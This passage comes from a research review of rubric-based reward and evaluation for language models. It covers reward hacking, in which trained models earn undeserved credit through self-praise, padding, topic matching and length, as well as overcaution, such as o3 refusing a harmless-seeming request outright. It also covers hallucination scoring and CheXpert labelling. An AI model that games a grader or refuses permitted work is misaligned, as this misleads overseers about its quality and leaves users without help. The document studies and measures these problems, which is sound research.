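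Marking one criterion at a time costs more but seems to help. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82% this way and 70% when it marked the whole list at once. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers had already discarded the criteria on which judges agreed when marking whole lists. Peng and colleagues found little difference for research reports, but for coding records every judge they tested did worse with four or five criteria at a time, often by more than ten percentage points.

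Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict also helped, but more votes added little. Using different judges might help more, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made largely different mistakes, which overlapped by an average of only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records. The benefit may be smaller in general. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic grading, cites one in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

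The choice of judge can change a score considerably, even when the rubric and the responses stay the same. Pan and colleagues had three judges mark one model's responses on an existing benchmark. When the judges marked all the criteria at once without explaining their reasoning, the score was 55% with GPT-5.1 and 80% with GPT-4o. When they explained their reasoning and marked each criterion separately, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. Rao and Callison-Burch found that OpenAI's research agent scored 0.62 with one judge and 0.77 with another, although both judges ranked the three agents tested in the same order. A rubric score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

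The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On science questions, GPT-5 wrongly marked 4.1% of all criteria as met and 2.9% as unmet. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues had used to train their model, wrongly marked 19.8% as met and 4.4% as unmet. Such leniency raises scores. In the rice example, wrongly crediting the response with reheating advice would raise its score from 0.7 to 1, and a model in training could learn to write responses that get such credit.

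## What does a model learn when a rubric is its reward?

Training on a rubric can lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. Mahmoud and colleagues separate two ways this can happen. The judge may credit a response with meeting a criterion that it doesn't meet, or it may mark every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. For example, if a rubric on storing cooked rice has no criterion about false statements, a response can cover every listed point, falsely claim that freezing kills all bacteria, and still get full marks. A more accurate judge would make the first kind of error less often, but it would still give this response full marks.

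### Counting undeserved credit

To measure how much the judge contributed to the problem, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted score described in the last section. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's responses to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. The panel's grades had no effect on training.

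The exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier. If a model gains credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects the one worth 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

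| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine, starting near 39% and increasing by about 25 percentage points.

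The rate covers only criteria whose mark has just changed. These probably include many borderline ones that the judge marks inconsistently, so 39% at the start doesn't mean that 39% of all credit was wrong. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer. But it leaves out any criterion that only two of the three panel models reject.

HealthBench scores give a better idea of how much is lost by training with the weak judge. The untrained model scored 21.4%. With the weak judge, it reached 29.3% at step 200 but fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it ended at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge therefore still improved the model on this test, but training for too long lost part of the gain.

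The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each grader with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. The panel's members had F1 scores of 79% to 81%, averaged over passes and failures, and the strong training judge scored 80%. When the panel and the strong judge disagree, there is little reason to assume the panel is right, so some of the exploitation measured under that judge may be the panel's error. The result for the weak judge is firmer because its scores were lower, at 75% and 76%. The researchers trained one model per setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

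### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four runs, the panel rejected 53,447 credits. GPT-5.4 generated an explanation of the judge's error in each case, and the explanations fell into three groups of similar size. An invented criterion can illustrate them: "Tells the user to refrigerate cooked rice within an hour because bacterial spores survive cooking."

| The judge's error | Invented response that it wrongly credits | Share of cases |
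|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | "Put the rice in the fridge within an hour." | 36.0% |
| Credits content that the response never states | "Spores survive cooking, so be careful with leftover rice." | 34.6% |
| Matches the topic instead of the claim | "Rice can carry bacteria, so reheat it until it steams." | 29.4% |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. A project can prevent many errors of the first kind by splitting a compound criterion in two. The others are harder to prevent by rewording, because the judge has to notice that something is missing.

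*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether judges' credits depend on the content a criterion requires. GPT-5.5 was told to delete all the required content from 1,000 responses that a judge had credited. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges kept 93% and 95% of the credits. Most of the credits therefore didn't depend on the required content, unless GPT-5.5 often left some of it behind. In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent operation, and whether the answer varied by region. A criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

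A model can earn a high score by claiming that its response is correct, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes. When the researchers told the judge not to reward such claims on their own and to quote supporting text for each criterion, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of that drop may come from requiring quotations, which would make any judge stricter.

### What the rubric leaves out

To look for gaps in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the medical model trained with the strong judge with the original model's responses on 500 prompts. The same three frontier models graded the responses with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

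The graders without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The proposed cause is an imbalance in the criteria. A language model sorted 12,956 of them by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something, such as at least three symptoms, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which penalise faults, such as medically incorrect statements, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither type. During training, the share of presence criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The imbalance is understandable, since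 it is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can mislead, ramble or sound too sure.

This evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained the model on a more balanced rubric. For the same prompt, responses that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). The trained model may therefore have made more mistakes mostly because it said more.

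The graders without the rubric also had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which favours the original model's style. The contrast between the two groups of graders was also much weaker on HealthBench questions. Excluding ties, graders with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, and graders without it preferred the original on 57%. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to absence criteria, so the milder result fits the proposed cause. However, the model had trained on the other rubrics but not on HealthBench's, which could also explain the difference.

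### Missing penalties or a faulty sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes much of it to the formula that combines the criteria. A weighted sum lets easy points make up for a serious failing, as with the dangerous bicarbonate dose. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the edits changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

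They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's own criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. Both scores are out of 100, and the trained models' scores are averages over three runs.

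| How the criteria became a reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure clause | 35.0 | 36.8 |

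After training with the weighted sum, the model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shorter answers didn't solve the problem. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum is part of the cause. An overall grade did slightly better, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that an overall grade is a better reward than a sum.

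Most of the loss remained under every formula, so missing penalties could still explain it. The failure clauses provide a small test of this explanation. Each clause names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a group's credit. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, roughly the variation between runs. But the clauses were specific to each group, so this result is weak evidence about a general penalty for padding or false claims.

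The effect also depends on the subject. Weighted-sum training lowered appropriateness by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but raised it by 16 in writing. The researchers couldn't establish why. Language models did the grading, as in the other experiments.

### Remedies for undeserved credit

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hide a random part of each rubric at every training step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable. A model might learn to open every answer with a bulleted list because this satisfies a criterion like "well-organized" on thousands of prompts. If that criterion is often missing, the list raises the reward less reliably. The researchers present this explanation as an intuition they have not tested.

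They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the responses. For the model with 8 billion parameters, hiding about half the criteria had these effects on Sonnet's scores:

| | Best score, full rubric | Best score, half hidden | Late average, full rubric | Late average, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

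Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would give a better model than dropout produced on average late in training, but finding that point requires regular grading by a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much per token. Hiding similar criteria together helped further. If two criteria reward the same thing and each is independently hidden half the time, the model is still rewarded for it three quarters of the time.

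Dropout addresses the judge's errors. With dropout, Sonnet rejected fewer of the credits that GPT-4o-mini gave, but Sonnet graded against the same kind of rubric, so the experiment can't show whether dropout makes up for criteria missing from the rubric.

Fan and Yoon change both the grading and the rubric. Their judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the response meets it, whether the response contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the types of criteria that the model often fails. It also rewrites ambiguous criteria. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a rewrite only if it brings the judge's grades on held-out responses closer to those of stronger models.

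These steps target judge errors and the loose wording that encourages them. A rewrite has to preserve the original requirement, so it can't add a missing one, although a separate part of the reward does penalise irrelevance and padding. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with fixed answers, Qwen3-4B scored 78.4% with MetaRubric, 76.6% with Dr. GRPO (a variant of the training algorithm that doesn't change the rubric), and 72.4% with standard training. Qwen3-8B scored 76.8% with MetaRubric and 76.4% with Dr. GRPO. Each setting was run only once, so MetaRubric's lead over Dr. GRPO could easily be due to chance.

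A program can check some criteria without a judge's opinion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the right answer. The extracting model never sees the right answer, so it can't copy it by mistake. On tasks involving images, combining this method with a judge for the remaining criteria raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only answers that a program could check. Extracting and comparing values can't check a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly".

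### Detecting exploitation during training

A developer who knows when a model starts exploiting its reward can stop training or repair the reward. Testing a detector requires a known starting point, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge weaknesses, such as a bonus for responses that praised themselves or used certain words. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded behavior was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 36.1%, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4%.

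The researchers' detector is an AI agent that compares early and late responses in the training log, without being told which weakness they planted. Its best version detected all six cases. Four of its estimated starting points fell inside the researchers' calculated range, and the other two missed by 11 steps in total. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases, probably because a phrase looks suspicious only once it appears in many responses. Real judges have many weaknesses at once, which would make detection harder. The agent also doesn't repair the weaknesses it finds.

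Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. The model writes responses while it can see the rubric, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would be to write them without seeing it. This difference shrinks while training is working. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the weak judge's reward didn't show when to stop. But the method uses responses written to fit the rubric as its standard, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric.

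### Remedies for gaps in the rubric

*CARE* (2026) points out that a flawed criterion and a missing one need different repairs. A project should rewrite a criterion that has a loophole and add one for a fault the rubric doesn't cover, but someone has to discover the problem before either repair is possible.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for problems in a rubric before training begins. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but does the task badly. In a simple example, the rubric checks only whether the response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. If a separate judge confirms that the fault is serious, another model revises the rubric until the bad response loses points. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

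The repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad response. The rubrics stayed about the same length, so the gain didn't come from adding criteria.

Training with the repaired rubrics as the reward gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, across three models and five measures. The evidence that the repairs prevent reward hacking is indirect. When a judge compared answers without the rubric and adjusted for length, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with repaired rubrics and to 18.2% with unrepaired ones. Because the win rate rose even with unrepaired rubrics, this training didn't produce the reversal seen in medicine and can't show whether the repairs would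 have prevented it.

A model may discover tricks in training that an attacker wouldn't think of. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds new criteria while training an agent that searches the web and writes long, cited answers. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the agent's current answers and the material the agent found. It then writes positive criteria for strengths that the rubric doesn't yet reward, and negative ones for faults it observes. For example, an agent can make its citations look more precise by copying passages word for word, and a negative criterion can penalise this once it appears.

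To limit overhead, the system keeps the new criteria that best separate the current answers and drops any on which all the answers score the same. It therefore drops a criterion against copying once the agent stops copying, and GPT-4.1 has to write it again if the copying resumes.

This stage of training raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The procedure also rewarded searching and good citations, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the negative criteria. All four benchmarks grade with rubrics. To find out whether the new criteria closed the gap that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, someone would have to ask graders without a rubric, preferably people, whether they prefer the agent's answers from before or after this training.

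## How should labels treat uncertainty, abstention and refusal?

A rubric with few penalties rewards a model for saying too much. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking similarly rewards guessing on questions that the model can't answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

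Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 more right and scores 70, but also gives 30 false answers.

A penalty for errors can reverse this ranking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right,

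expected score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, though the paper gives 2, which appears to be a slip. The table shows the expected score for answering.

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong marking | *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | *t* = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
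|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3, the model that abstains still scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 70 − 90 = −20.

### The argument about hallucination

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The paper by Kalai and colleagues explains them in two steps, and only the first rests on a substantial proof.

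The first step concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the resulting model will make errors even if the text contains none. They compare writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones, using an equal mix of statements from the training text and random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain level. They then show that

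error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ.

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and pretraining tends to make it small. The fraction is also small when there are many wrong answers for each right one, as with birthdays. A model that misjudges whether birthday statements are true 10% of the time will therefore generate false ones at least about 20% of the time.

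Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next. For facts like these, the error rate depends on how many appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% do, a pretrained model should get roughly 20% or more wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. When many facts appear only once, it implies that many others never appear. If the training text would state a date for one of these unseen birthdays, a model that imitates the text will state one too, and will almost always be wrong. The exact minimum error rate is somewhat lower than 20% because the formula subtracts several terms, one of which is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 points with 100 million.

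Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else.

The second step explains why models still guess after the further training that turns them from pretrained models into assistants. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers compete on. They examined ten popular ones, including SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model score answers on a 10-point scale, where "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods.

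Guessing certainly raises a right-or-wrong score. The claim that such scores cause models to hallucinate is only an inference, because Kalai and colleagues don't train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. The inference is plausible, since developers choose training methods partly by their benchmark results. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. That suggests a cause in later training but doesn't identify it. Preference labels could have the same effect if annotators favour confident replies, much as users' ratings seem to have favoured sycophantic ones.

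### Objections to penalties

The theory assumes that every response is either valid or an error. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the framework defined a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper instead starts with responses already divided into valid and invalid. That works for birthdays, but nobody can divide the responses to the jail tweet this way without first deciding what "toxic" means.

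Kalai and colleagues themselves call the choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones is wrong, but nothing in the prompt shows that. A label for "asked a useful question" would reward the best response here, but it would need a definition of "useful".

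Penalties for wrong answers also increase the effect of answer-key faults on scores. Suppose a key rejects 30% of correct answers on a 100-question test. Under right-or-wrong marking, a model that answers every question correctly scores 70. With a 3-point penalty for each answer marked wrong, it scores 70 − 90 = −20, which is worse than the zero it would get by abstaining on everything. A team therefore has to check its key before adding a large penalty, especially for benchmarks like SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD, where audits have found many faulty items.

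The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose may do far more harm than a wrong film title. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend stating the threshold in each question's instructions, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A single model can then do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds the one stated. If the threshold is hidden, the penalty for wrong answers determines whether a model that often abstains outscores one that rarely does. Testers can check whether a model applies the stated threshold by asking the same questions at several thresholds and seeing whether errors become rarer as the threshold rises.

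They also want these instructions added to the main benchmarks, not just to separate hallucination tests. Otherwise, a model that abstains appropriately might score higher on one specialist test but lower on nine others. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

### How often current models guess

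Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models, already penalises errors. Its net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. That is a penalty of 1, so answering pays if a model is more than 50% confident. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

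The rate shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one. The highest figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Those for Claude Opus 5.5 and the high-effort Gemini models come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the medium-effort figure comes from the test's leaderboard.

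| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are correct. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 12% wrongly, which is 57% of the questions it doesn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. A user who needs an answer would usually be better off with Fable, but a system that can look up what the model doesn't know might benefit more from a low rate.

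The table doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because the models differ in size, training data and knowledge as well as in how their developers may have scored abstention. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that accuracy on the test is closely correlated with model size, and a model that knows more is left with a different set of questions on which to guess or abstain. Even for a single model trained on one set of labels, Gemini 4 Carbon, the rate nearly triples when it reasons at greater effort.

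Successive models from one developer make a somewhat better comparison. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Those figures come from an older set of questions and aren't comparable with the table. A developer can evidently reduce guessing without giving up correct answers, but the figures don't show whether OpenAI did so by changing its labels.

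Right-or-wrong marking hides such differences. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, 39%. Their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions that they answered wrongly, were 64% and 81%, or about 39% and 49% of all questions.

Abstaining now earns some credit in a widely followed ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in the firm's overall index and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and abstains on the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, so it earns 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination, a total of 8.5. If it guesses on ten of the unanswered questions and gets half right, its accuracy rises to 65%, but its hallucination rate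 rises to 25/35, or 71%, and its total falls to about 7.9. The rule discourages guessing in this case, but the confidence at which a guess would raise the score depends on the model's other results. The instructions therefore couldn't state that threshold, which Kalai and colleagues recommend they do.

### Uncertain findings in chest X-rays

If a schema includes an "unclear" option, developers have to decide what a model should learn from it. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) faced this decision in *CheXpert*, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They wrote a program that used radiologists' reports to mark 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, it marked edema (fluid in the lungs) as negative when a radiologist wrote "no evidence of pulmonary edema", and as uncertain when a radiologist wrote that a pattern "may represent" edema.

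Uncertain labels were common. Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, had 23,976 uncertain labels and only 12,730 positive ones. Irvin and colleagues trained models with five ways of handling uncertain labels. In the first four, they left the labels out, counted them all as negative, counted them all as positive, or made "uncertain" its own class. In the fifth, they trained a model without the uncertain labels, then replaced each one with that model's predicted probability, a kind of soft label. The table shows each model's AUROC on 200 cases that three radiologists had labeled.

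| Treatment of uncertain labels | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Positive | **0.858** | 0.832 | 0.899 | **0.941** | 0.934 |
| Replaced by a model's prediction | 0.833 | 0.831 | **0.939** | 0.935 | 0.932 |
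| Separate class | 0.821 | **0.854** | 0.937 | 0.928 | **0.936** |

The best way to treat uncertain labels differed by condition, but most of the differences were tiny, and even the larger ones had overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers also used these 200 cases to choose which versions of each model to combine. Counting uncertain labels as positive gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation, although at least half of the resulting positive labels for both conditions had been uncertain. This is probably because "possible atelectasis" in a report usually turns out to be atelectasis, while "possible consolidation" more often turns out to be something else. A team could check this by having radiologists review a few hundred uncertain cases for each condition before deciding how to treat the labels.

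The "uncertain" label also combines cases where the radiologist was unsure with cases where the report was ambiguous. "Heart size is stable", for example, doesn't indicate whether the heart is enlarged. A model can learn to recognize a borderline image, but nothing in the image shows that the report was vague.

Borgohain and Mariathas's HealthBench results suggest that the two kinds of uncertainty should be recorded separately, since physicians disagreed more over unclear questions but not over medically unsettled ones. Judging chatbot replies is a different task from reading X-rays, so the results support the distinction but don't show that it would improve an X-ray model. Researchers who use CheXpert still mostly inherit the single uncertain label. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) describes the same ways of handling it six years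 later.

The test labels didn't record uncertainty either. The three radiologists could call a finding present, likely, unlikely or absent, but Irvin and colleagues merged the first two into "positive" and the last two into "negative", then took a majority vote. The scores therefore measure how well each model separated positive from negative cases, but not whether it was unsure about the same images as the radiologists.

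### From refusing requests to grading responses

Safety training also used to give a model two options, complying or refusing. Developers labeled each request with one of them, mostly by the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how this could fail in OpenAI's o3. They asked it twice for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused and offered nothing else when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

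For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began grading the response instead of the request. Its policy on wrongdoing now depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier, rather than on whether the request sought instructions. A model may therefore describe common methods of car theft in general terms but not explain how to carry them out. The one exception is when a user states an intent to do harm, in which case the model should refuse even general information.

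Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning, each response receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both from 0 to 1, and

reward = *h* × *s*.

A response can be helpful either by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests, for example with a safer alternative. These invented scores show how the formula might treat four answers to a question about how car thieves work:

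| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A refusal with no explanation | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A general overview, with advice on protecting a car | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The same overview with slightly too much detail | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Under the old labels, the first and third responses would both have counted as complying. Multiplying the scores also avoids the problem with weighted sums in rubrics, since no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of 0. However, the last row shows that a mild violation can still score higher than a fully safe answer if it is helpful enough, so the formula doesn't enforce the policy as strictly as OpenAI's description suggests.

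### Comparing the two kinds of safety training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. A judge model graded four responses from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

In the controlled pair, the new training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a harmless or harmful purpose. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious prompts overall, but fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts, and on malicious ones it rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

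GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Labels that only marked responses as safe or unsafe would have counted all the unsafe responses as equal failures.

Reviewers then compared pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five of them judged each pair, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which response.

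| Model | Responses rated safe | Comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The human ratings are stronger evidence about helpfulness than the judge's scores. The judge's scale gave a bare refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3, so the large gain it measured on malicious prompts comes partly from counting such replies as helpful. The human reviewers used their own judgement and still preferred the new responses. The controlled comparison changed both the training examples and the reward, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the reward.

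The results are less informative about excessive refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. Responses to harmless prompts became more helpful, which suggests that excessive refusal became less common, but responses can become more helpful for other reasons, and the gain in the controlled pair was small. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later paper, keeps the distinction between complying and refusing, and steers the model towards explaining its refusals and offering constructive alternatives. If such a system mistakes a chemistry student's harmless question for a dangerous one, the student still doesn't get an answer, even if the refusal is more helpful.
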